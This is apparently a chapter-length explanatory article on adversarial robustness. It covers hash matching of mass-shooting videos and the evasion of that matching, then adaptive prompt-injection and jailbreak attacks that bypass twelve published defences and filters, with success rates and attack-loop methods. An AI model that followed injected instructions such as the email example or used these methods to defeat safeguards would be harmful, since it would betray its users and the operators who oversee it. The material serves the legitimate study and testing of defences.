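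A certified defence's guarantee holds against every attack within its radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but doesn't cover attacks outside it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that gets past certified defences by making larger changes that still look natural. These changes fall outside the radius, so the guarantee still holds, but the attack shows how little the radius covers.

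### Whether real attackers respect the limit

One objection to this work is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. The attackers behind the phishing pages in NIST's catalogue cropped, masked and blurred images, which can change many pixels by far more than 8 steps. They needed victims to trust the page, and victims don't have the original to compare it with. A pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can break the limit in thousands of places, though nobody would see a difference. Training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes also gives it little protection against other kinds of change.

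RobustBench defends the limit partly because it is the best-studied setting and therefore the place to start, and also points to uses in security and in making networks easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues had a more basic reason. If a change is too small for a camera or file format to record, a classifier should give the same answer as before, so a different answer is clearly an error. With larger changes, people may disagree about what the altered picture shows.

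The pixel limit is more useful for showing that a defence is weak than for predicting what attackers will do. An attacker who can edit an image file freely can also make changes within the limit, so a defence that scores 74% there can do no better against that attacker and may do much worse. This doesn't apply to an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the camera angle and lighting also affect the pixels, and the attacker can't control them exactly.

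The defences that failed between 2016 and 2020 therefore failed at a fairly easy version of the task, with a known limit on the attacker and a known right answer for every picture. Defenders of language models have no comparable limit on attackers to rely on. Some image attackers must keep the picture recognisable. For example, someone who re-uploads a banned video wants people to watch it, but even they can crop it, mirror it or add a border.

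## The Christchurch video and the limits of matching copies

On 15 March 2019, a white nationalist shot and killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook took the video down, after police contacted the company, it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), traces the video's wider spread to that copy.

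In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or 17 a second on average. It blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and took down about 300,000 after users had posted them, so the automatic check missed about a fifth of the copies Facebook knew about. The true share was higher, because these figures exclude copies nobody had found. Facebook later gave a total of 4.5 million items related to the attack, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

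### How a fingerprint recognises a copy

A platform could block exact copies of a banned file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different checksum. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint calculated from what a picture looks like, so a small edit should change it only slightly. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, services store perceptual hashes of harmful images in a database and check new uploads for the same or similar pictures.

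A toy system illustrates what "similar" means. It shrinks one frame of a video to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the frame's average and 0 for the rest, which gives a 64-bit fingerprint. The system counts the bits that differ between two frames' fingerprints and declares a match if the count is within a chosen limit. An exact copy differs in no bits, while two unrelated frames differ in about 32, because about half their bits agree by chance.

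Suppose editing a video gives each bit a 20% chance of changing, so an edited copy typically differs from the original in about 13 bits. Suppose also that 10 million innocent videos arrive and that all the bits vary independently.

| Differing bits allowed | Edited copies caught | Innocent videos matched, one fingerprint on the list | Innocent videos matched, 800 fingerprints on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
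| 8 | 8% | Under 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 48% | 2 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 87% | 390 | 300,000 |

A looser limit catches far more edited copies but also far more innocent videos, as a lower threshold does for any classifier. Real pictures would probably cause more false matches than these, because many share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. An operator can improve the trade-off by using longer fingerprints and requiring many frames to match, but still has to choose a limit.

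The operator can also keep the limit strict and add each edited version's fingerprint to the list. This works well against further copies of that version and produces few false matches, but somebody has to find each version first.

### Variants and volume

Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video, with an average of nearly 1,900 known copies each, so most uploads must have repeated a version already in circulation. Matching handles repeats easily once the fingerprint is on the list. Rosen blames the failures on the number of different versions. A core group kept re-uploading copies they had edited to defeat Facebook's detection. Many other people unintentionally made the video harder to match by the way they copied it.

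The same technology had worked well against ISIS propaganda, which a small, committed audience shared and news organisations did not rebroadcast. Testing it on that material would have given Facebook little warning of what happened in March 2019. During the crisis, the company added a system that compared soundtracks. It did not depend on the picture, so it could recognise some copies that the first system had missed.

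Facebook also had classifiers that looked for violence without needing a fingerprint, but the livestream did not trigger them. Rosen says that training them would take many examples of such footage, which is rare. A more sensitive classifier might also flag thousands of livestreamed video games, and reviewers sorting through them could miss a real attack.

YouTube's reviewers came under that kind of pressure within hours. Copies arrived at up to one a second, and the company eventually removed tens of thousands. Its software normally flagged suspicious videos and left the decision to people. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each video, one upload a second would keep 120 reviewers constantly busy, not counting the innocent videos that the software also flagged. YouTube decided to skip human review and remove everything its algorithms flagged. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer,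 said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that the volume and the many versions had forced this decision. 1News' *YouTube saw 'tens of thousands' of Christchurch attack videos uploaded* (2019) reports that YouTube also stopped users from sorting search results by upload date, which made the newest copies harder to find.

Variants and volume cause different failures. A new version can evade the automatic match even if only one person uploads it and every reviewer is free. A million copies of a version already on the list take up no reviewer time, because the software blocks them all. Reviewers become saturated when many people upload versions that the software misses or cannot classify with confidence. Hiring more reviewers helps a platform find new versions sooner and add their fingerprints before thousands more copies arrive,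 though it does not directly improve the match.

### Sharing fingerprints between companies

Companies can save each other review work by sharing what their reviewers find. Facebook shared fingerprints of its 800 or so versions through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies had founded in 2017. Members exchange fingerprints, not videos, and each decides under its own rules how to handle a match. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes. In the toy system, a list of that length would wrongly match about 6,700 of the 10 million innocent videos even at the strictest of the three limits, so a shared database needs more discriminating fingerprints than 64 bits can provide.

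After Christchurch, the members also agreed on an emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. It applied when an attacker or accomplice had filmed a murder or attempted murder and the footage was on a member's platform, or so widely available that it was bound to get there. GIFCT then alerted every member and allowed fingerprints of the footage into the database.

The protocol had a serious test on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, a platform used mainly for video games. Twitch said it removed the stream in less than two minutes (Hadero, 2022), but copies still got out. The shooting began at 2.30 pm and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4.52 pm, according to the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. Anyone spreading the footage therefore had more than two hours before the companies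 began sharing fingerprints under the protocol.

Over the next 26 hours, members added about 870 visually distinct items, including about 740 still images and 130 videos, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022). GIFCT counts items as distinct if a person could see a difference between them, so one item may cover many nearly identical files. There were far fewer versions of the video than after Christchurch, but GIFCT warns that the number does not show how often people uploaded or watched the footage.

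The database also did not cover links. A user could link from Facebook to a copy on a site outside GIFCT without uploading any video for Facebook to check. Tech Policy Press reports that users shared one such link more than 12,000 times before Facebook removed it. GIFCT had already announced that it would add fingerprints for links, but they were not ready.

Opinions differed on whether the response had worked. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official working on the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies, told RNZ (2022) that the new tools had kept the Buffalo video from going viral, whereas after Christchurch people all over the world had seen the footage turn up in their feeds. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that the companies had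 largely failed to stop re-uploads and that millions of people had watched and shared the video. Both may be right, because platforms can make people much less likely to come across a video by accident while those who look for it still find it easily.

The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, later found dozens of copies of the Christchurch and Buffalo videos, and of one from a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, still available on several platforms. Users had posted more of them on the day of each attack or the day after than at any other time. A platform that starts matching a few hours late therefore misses copies posted during the busiest period and has to search for them afterwards.

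### San Diego in 2026

On 18 May 2026, two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* found that they showed the attack on a private video call over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. At least three people watched, including one who saw it through a second call on the chat service Discord and recorded it. The recording later circulated online, including on websites that specialise in violent footage. Twitch had cut off an attack stream in 2022, but this time no public platform had a stream to cut off, so the companies could only look for copies.

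GIFCT activated its procedure, now called a Perpetrator Content Incident, at 11.18 am on the day after the attack and kept it open for nearly 46 hours. According to GIFCT (2026), members added about 110 visually distinct items, about an eighth of the Buffalo total. The lower figure could mean that fewer people tried to spread the footage, that members blocked it before many versions appeared, or that they reported fewer of the versions they found. GIFCT did not publish how many copies members blocked or how many views the rest received, so leakage cannot be measured in this case.

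X, formerly Twitter, had also left GIFCT in 2025, saying it wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. The Southern Poverty Law Center had found most copies of the three earlier videos on X. X can still match videos itself, but it no longer shares the versions its staff find with other companies through GIFCT, or receives theirs.

Emergencies of this kind have become more frequent, at least by GIFCT's count. Its *Incident Response Activity* lists ten Perpetrator Content Incidents in 2026 up to mid-November. The categories that this one replaced were activated 11 times in the six years from 2019 to 2024. Part of the increase may come from changes in the criteria or a larger membership, but moderators who were used to long gaps between such events had to deal with three in nine days in October.

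### Journalism and evidence

Even with better fingerprints, automatic removal could still take down legitimate news. A news report and a post that celebrates the killer may show the same ten seconds of footage. Both are correct matches, so the platform has to judge why somebody posted each one. YouTube says its reviewers may leave a video up if it has an educational or documentary purpose, but the company gave up that judgement when it suspended human review in 2019. Mohan said YouTube had understood that it would remove legitimate news, and that the organisations affected could appeal. But an appeal takes time, and public interest may have faded before YouTube restores the report. A witness who posts a single video may not appeal at all.

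Facebook avoided having to judge why people shared the footage by banning it even in excerpts from news reports. A correct match was then enough to justify removal, so the company needed fewer human decisions. The rule itself restricted journalism, even when the matching was accurate.

Footage can also be evidence. CBS News used recordings from San Diego to establish who had watched the attack and that one viewer had urged another to get someone to call the police. Associated Press' *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting charged with murder* (2026) reports that in August prosecutors charged a 17-year-old with murder by aiding and abetting. The teenager had recorded the livestream and spread the attackers' writings. A platform can hide a video from the public and still keep a copy for investigators. Discord said it had preserved information about the attack and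 passed it to the police. But reporters and outside researchers cannot check an official account against a copy that only the company and the police hold.

These are good reasons to limit automatic removal, but leaving the videos up does harm too. The San Diego attackers cited the Christchurch killer as one of their models. Ofcom decided in its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) to use its codes to tell many large or high-risk platforms to prepare for such emergencies, because ordinary moderation may not be enough. The measures still needed to go through Parliament. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom recognised that faster decisions might cause more mistakes, but considered the measures proportionate to the danger.

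Ofcom also wants platforms to record an analysis after each crisis. That analysis would be a good place to count the innocent videos they removed. A platform that suspends human review for two days could have its reviewers check the removals once uploads slow down, and restore the news reports without waiting for appeals.

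## Twelve language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

A company that runs a chatbot can't check requests against a banned original, as a video platform can with new uploads, because people can word a request for dangerous help in any number of ways. The company also faces two kinds of attacker, since the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email, to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The agent receives the user's request and that message as one stream of text, and may follow the instruction as well as the request.

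In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences against these attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### The defences and the attackers

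Three of the twelve defences work by prompting, which changes the text around the model's input without changing the model. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO adds protective wording found by a computer search.

Three more defences retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions in outside material, while Circuit Breakers trains it to derail its answer when it starts to produce something harmful. Another four (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, separate classifiers that check what goes into the model or comes out of it.

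The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside material probably caused it.

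All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes a piece of text, sends it to the defended system, scores the response, and revises the most promising attempts. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attack calculates which change of wording would help most, as attacks on image classifiers do for pixels. It is less reliable on text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word can only be swapped for another word. The researchers used it only on RPO.
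- In reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training writes the attacks and learns from the scores. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
- In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

### Results by family

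The prompting defences barely reduced the search attack's success rate when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent. The attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios against spotlighting and 95% against sandwiching, compared with 100% against no defence. Retraining the model did no better. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, but the search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers.

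The search attack also got past Data Sentinel in every case. The tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much it helps an attacker to know about a defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know it was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

People beat every challenge in the contest without being told which defences they might face. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. But hundreds of people took part, and the search had one run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore better evidence that a crowd is strong than that a typical human attacker outperforms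 the search.

The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With MELON, the rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would matter to an attacker with few attempts. With PromptGuard, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so much of the variation probably comes from who took part and how often they resubmitted a text that had worked.

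### What a filter added

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each of the four filters. "Ordinary tasks" is the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed. The last column counts only successful searches.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
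| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard would have scored perfectly on a static test. It resisted the search attack better than the other filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness. Their own figures don't support this for PromptGuard, which lowered task completion by two percentage points, although it also stopped very few attacks. They doubt that the stricter filters would keep their advantage at a false positive rate that customers would accept. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block real ones.

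The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no defence. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios, and Spotlighting reduced that to 47% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The difference, about 22 of 80 scenarios, is too large to put down to chance, and it conflicts with the researchers' statement that prompting defences added no robustness. They expect an attack with a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

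Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they found that combining several did not stop their own attacks. The earlier paper *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompt-injection defences one at a time and left combinations for later work. It used 100 cases and two small open models, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

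Zhan and colleagues used gradient attacks with white-box access and added fooling the detector to the attacker's objective, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones. Another detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of the gibberish that an ordinary gradient attack produces, but only 1% of attacks once the attacker also optimised for plausible wording.

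The original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the two models when it was undefended. The adapted attacks were much stronger and would presumably have worked on the undefended model too, so the rise to more than 50% doesn't mean that the defences made the model weaker.

### Attackers that learn from each reply

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an automated attacker gains by reacting to the defender's replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that has to protect a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read every earlier reply, while the defender started each round with no memory of previous ones. The table shows how often an attack had succeeded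 by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. The number of attempts alone does not explain the rise. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not.

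However, part of the contrast between the first and fifteenth rounds comes from the design. Jain and colleagues had revised the scenarios so that successes could emerge over several rounds, and a scenario in which the attack succeeded immediately would have shown less of the effect. They also found far lower success rates than those in the 2025 tests, using mostly newer defenders, different tasks and many fewer attempts.

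Results also depended on which model attacked. Across all three defenders, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. A model may refuse to write an attack, so a weak result can reflect the attacker's own safety training. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that more capable attackers did better, in tests of models up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A library of attack strategies helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones. In one comparison, the paper's adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing automated attack broke 2.

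A defender that remembers earlier exchanges can make it harder for attackers to learn. When Jain and colleagues gave the defender this memory, attackers using the same instructions won 17 of 54 contests instead of 31, and attackers with instructions written for a defender with a memory won only 8. The protection works only within one conversation, so an attacker who can start a new one for each attempt avoids it.

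### Access, budgets and scoring

Some of these attackers had information that a real attacker might lack. The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually sees none of this and may have only one chance.

But the attacker can rehearse, because anyone can download three of the four filters or sign up for the same AI product as the victim. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs to test how well rehearsed attacks carry over. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 12% against a different model. An attacker who knows which model the victim uses can therefore gain a lot from rehearsing. The low success rate against a different model also helps explain why old attacks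 collected against other models are a weak test of a new one.

The search attack had a budget of 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows median query counts of 13 to 46. These medians exclude failed attacks, so they understate how many queries an attacker should expect to need. Even so, an operator who hopes to make attacks too expensive gains little by raising the typical number of automated queries from 13 to 46. Nasr and colleagues defend large budgets in any case.

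Most of the twelve defences came from research papers, although Model Armor is a commercial service. The list did not include the classifiers that AI companies run on their own chatbots to block help with weapons, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The results are a reason to distrust untested claims about such systems, but they do not measure how well those systems work.

Automatic scoring can overcount or undercount successful attacks. An attacker trained to raise a score may do so without achieving anything, as Nasr and colleagues found when testing StruQ. Their attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it and raised the score while revealing nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise testers to match the score closely to real success and to read the attacks themselves. AgentDojo is less prone to this problem because it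 checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, and human judges settled disputed entries in the contest. The perfect result against Circuit Breakers calls for more caution because the attacker was trained partly to satisfy an automatic judge of harmfulness, and they warn that such judges can be fooled.

Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in their 945 main contests. Including secrets that the defender repeated while refusing raised the count to 152. Leaving out cases in which a defender may have approved repaired code lowered it to 97. The abstract on the conference site gives 15-round success rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, slightly higher than the revised paper's 7.9% to 16.8%. None of these changes removes the gap between the first round and the fifteenth, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

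### What counts as a fair test

Nasr and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues in their 2019 guide, want a defence to survive determined attacks by people who know its design. They add that withstanding one particular automated attack should not become the goal. They ask researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to publish code that outsiders can easily attack. They also ask AI companies to tell their human red teams about every defence in the system.

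This standard can expose a broken defence, but it is less useful for comparing two defences that both break. Tests on images can hold every attacker to the same limit on pixel changes. Attackers can usually change text almost without restriction, so *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of testing tools, records queries and elapsed time instead. It separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of running it repeatedly until it works.

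*AutoPI* (2026) reports success as a function of the number of attempts, so readers can see how many attempts each success rate took. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same query limit and only black-box access, partly because a real attacker pays for each query and risks discovery by sending many suspicious ones. It also excludes attacks that develop over a conversation, so a defence that does well in its tests still needs a test like Jain's.

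Researchers have begun to test newer defences against adaptive attackers from the start. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* used six black-box attacks, though on only ten cases from each group of tasks. *CoER* (2026) trains a defender against an attacker that improves alongside it, the approach that worked best for image classifiers. When the researchers froze the defender and kept training the attacker, the attacker still rarely succeeded on 1,187 held-out cases. However, that attacker had been trained alongside the defender, and an unrelated one might find weaknesses it did not explore.

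Some filters have also held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated campaigns of 500 rounds against systems with information to protect. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking an answer for known secret text is a much narrower job than deciding whether an office note is genuine, so this result is weak evidence about filters that have to judge intent. A check for exact wording could also miss a disguised secret.

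Nasr and colleagues left out another promising group of defences, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. An instruction hidden in an email then arrives too late to change the plan, so their attack would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios they chose. But such an agent cannot do tasks that depend on an email's contents, such as carrying out a colleague's written request.

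*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and other defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker would know the defence's rules and could try to trick the user into approving a forbidden action. Testers would report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval. In June 2026 the paper described these defences' performance under a strong adaptive test as unknown.

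## How success against language models grows with the number of attempts

The automated attackers that Jain and colleagues studied won more contests in later rounds because they learned from earlier replies. An attacker who learns nothing can also get through by trying repeatedly. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that ignores a hidden instruction once may follow it the next time. A program can also write hundreds of different instructions very cheaply.

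Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeed after many attempts as well as after one. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded more often, at rates of up to 92%.

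If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first figure is close to the actual rate, but the second is far too high.

### The tests of 2026

Anthropic has since dropped that test because its models resisted nearly all the attacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports four other tests.

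| Test | Scenarios | Who attacked | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (coding, computer use and other tools) | 28 | Contestants, whose 1,130 most transferable attacks Anthropic reused | Up to 15 |
| Coding | 40 | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 200 |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | 14 | Shade, trained directly on these scenarios | 200 |
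| Web browsing | 129 | Professional red-teamers | 10 |

The next table compares the measured results with what the formula predicts from each one-attempt rate. For the last three tests, the one-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the measured result is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In these tests, Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the public service, which may have had some.

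| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.7% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |

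The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every case. Rounding explains little of this, because even if the true one-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark were 0.15%, the formula would predict 2.2%.

Opus 5 had the lowest rate of any model on that benchmark, but the test was static, meaning nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5. The coding attacker had also trained against older models. Anthropic calls the threat model in its own tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's exact set-up. That description is fair for the computer-use test, but in the coding test an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably have done better, since Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks seldom carried over to a different model. Earlier cards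 included a live contest against the newest model, but the contest for Opus 5 was not ready in July.

Comparisons between companies depend heavily on results published by Anthropic. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and that Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore comes from Anthropic, a competitor, although Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and other AI developers.

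Later Anthropic models have not all improved on Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

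### Why some targets hold out

The formula fails most clearly in the computer-use test. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker's success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any scenario. In the browsing test, attacks worked in only 11 of 129 scenarios, but succeeded about 43% of the time in those 11.

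Once an attacker has broken an easy target, further successes against it don't increase the number of targets broken, but they still raise the average success rate. Using that average in the formula treats every target as equally easy to break.

A simple mixture of two kinds of target reproduces the Opus 4.5 results. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%. A single attempt on a random target then succeeds 4.7% of the time. Ten attempts per target break about 54% of the weaker targets, or 34% of all targets, and 100 attempts break nearly all the weaker ones, or 63% of all targets. Gray Swan measured 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The match is weak evidence for this mixture, because two of the three measurements went into choosing it and other mixtures would fit about as well. For example, one attempt in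 10,000 might succeed against the 37%, and a test that stops at 100 attempts could not distinguish those targets from ones that can never be broken.

Safeguards that lower the success rate of each attempt mainly protect targets that were already hard to break. Anthropic's "probes" check web pages, files and other material for hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. In the coding test, they cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. In the computer-use test, they cut the rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, probably by chance. The probes did little here because a target that breaks on 5% of attempts is almost certain to be broken within 200 attempts, and cutting that rate to 2% still leaves a 98% chance.

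With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which add a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none of the browsing attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. A better attacker may also succeed where others failed every time. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding test that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, but in the July tests Shade broke the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 38 when the model answered without reasoning first. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker.

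### From unequal targets to a power law

In 2024, researchers found that when they repeated jailbreak attempts many times, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, that logarithm nearly equals the share of targets still unbroken. At 99% success, for example, the logarithm is 0.01005 and the unbroken share is 0.01. Each further doubling of the attempts therefore cuts the unbroken share by about the same factor.

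This is puzzling because the formula for repeated attempts predicts a much faster, exponential fall, in which every extra attempt cuts the share by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues' *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that each target does follow the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average across targets, and only if the set contains enough very hard ones.

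The average share of targets unbroken after k attempts is

U(k) = the average over all targets of (1 − p)^k

where p is a target's own success rate per attempt. A target with p well above 1/k has almost certainly fallen after k attempts, while one with p well below 1/k has probably survived. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1/k. Suppose that the share of targets with a success rate below any small value p is proportional to p^b, for some positive number b. This is the "power-law tail" of hard targets in the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues. Replacing p with 1/k gives

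U(k) ≈ a constant × k^(−b)

which is a power law.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, b is 1 and the share of targets still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). The average success rate is 50%, yet 9% of targets survive ten attempts and 1% survive 100. If every target had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would survive ten attempts. When b is 0.5, there are more very hard targets, and the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the number left.

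The explanation also implies that the power law can break down. If 1% of attempts succeed against the hardest target in a set, the share of targets still unbroken starts to fall exponentially after a few hundred attempts and soon nears zero. If some targets never break, the curve flattens instead, as in the mixture that fits Opus 4.5. The difference matters to an operator whose users make millions of requests, but tests with 14 to 129 scenarios contain too few hard targets to show which will happen. Extending a curve from 200 attempts to a million is therefore mostly guesswork.

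### What a success costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a success is c/p. An operator can raise that cost by closing accounts. Suppose that it flags every failed attempt and bans an account after 50 flags, and that a replacement costs the attacker A. The chance that an account reaches its ban without a success is q = (1 − p)^50. The attacker loses a first account with probability q, a second with probability q², and so on, which adds up to q/(1 − q) accounts on average:

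expected cost per success = c/p + A × q/(1 − q)

The figures below use invented prices of two cents per attempt and $10 per replacement account to show how the model works. They exclude the cost of the first account, which the attacker needs in any case.

| Success rate per attempt | Cost without bans | Accounts lost on average | Cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.20 | 0.005 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $2 | 1.5 | $17 |
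| 0.1% | $20 | 19.5 | $215 |
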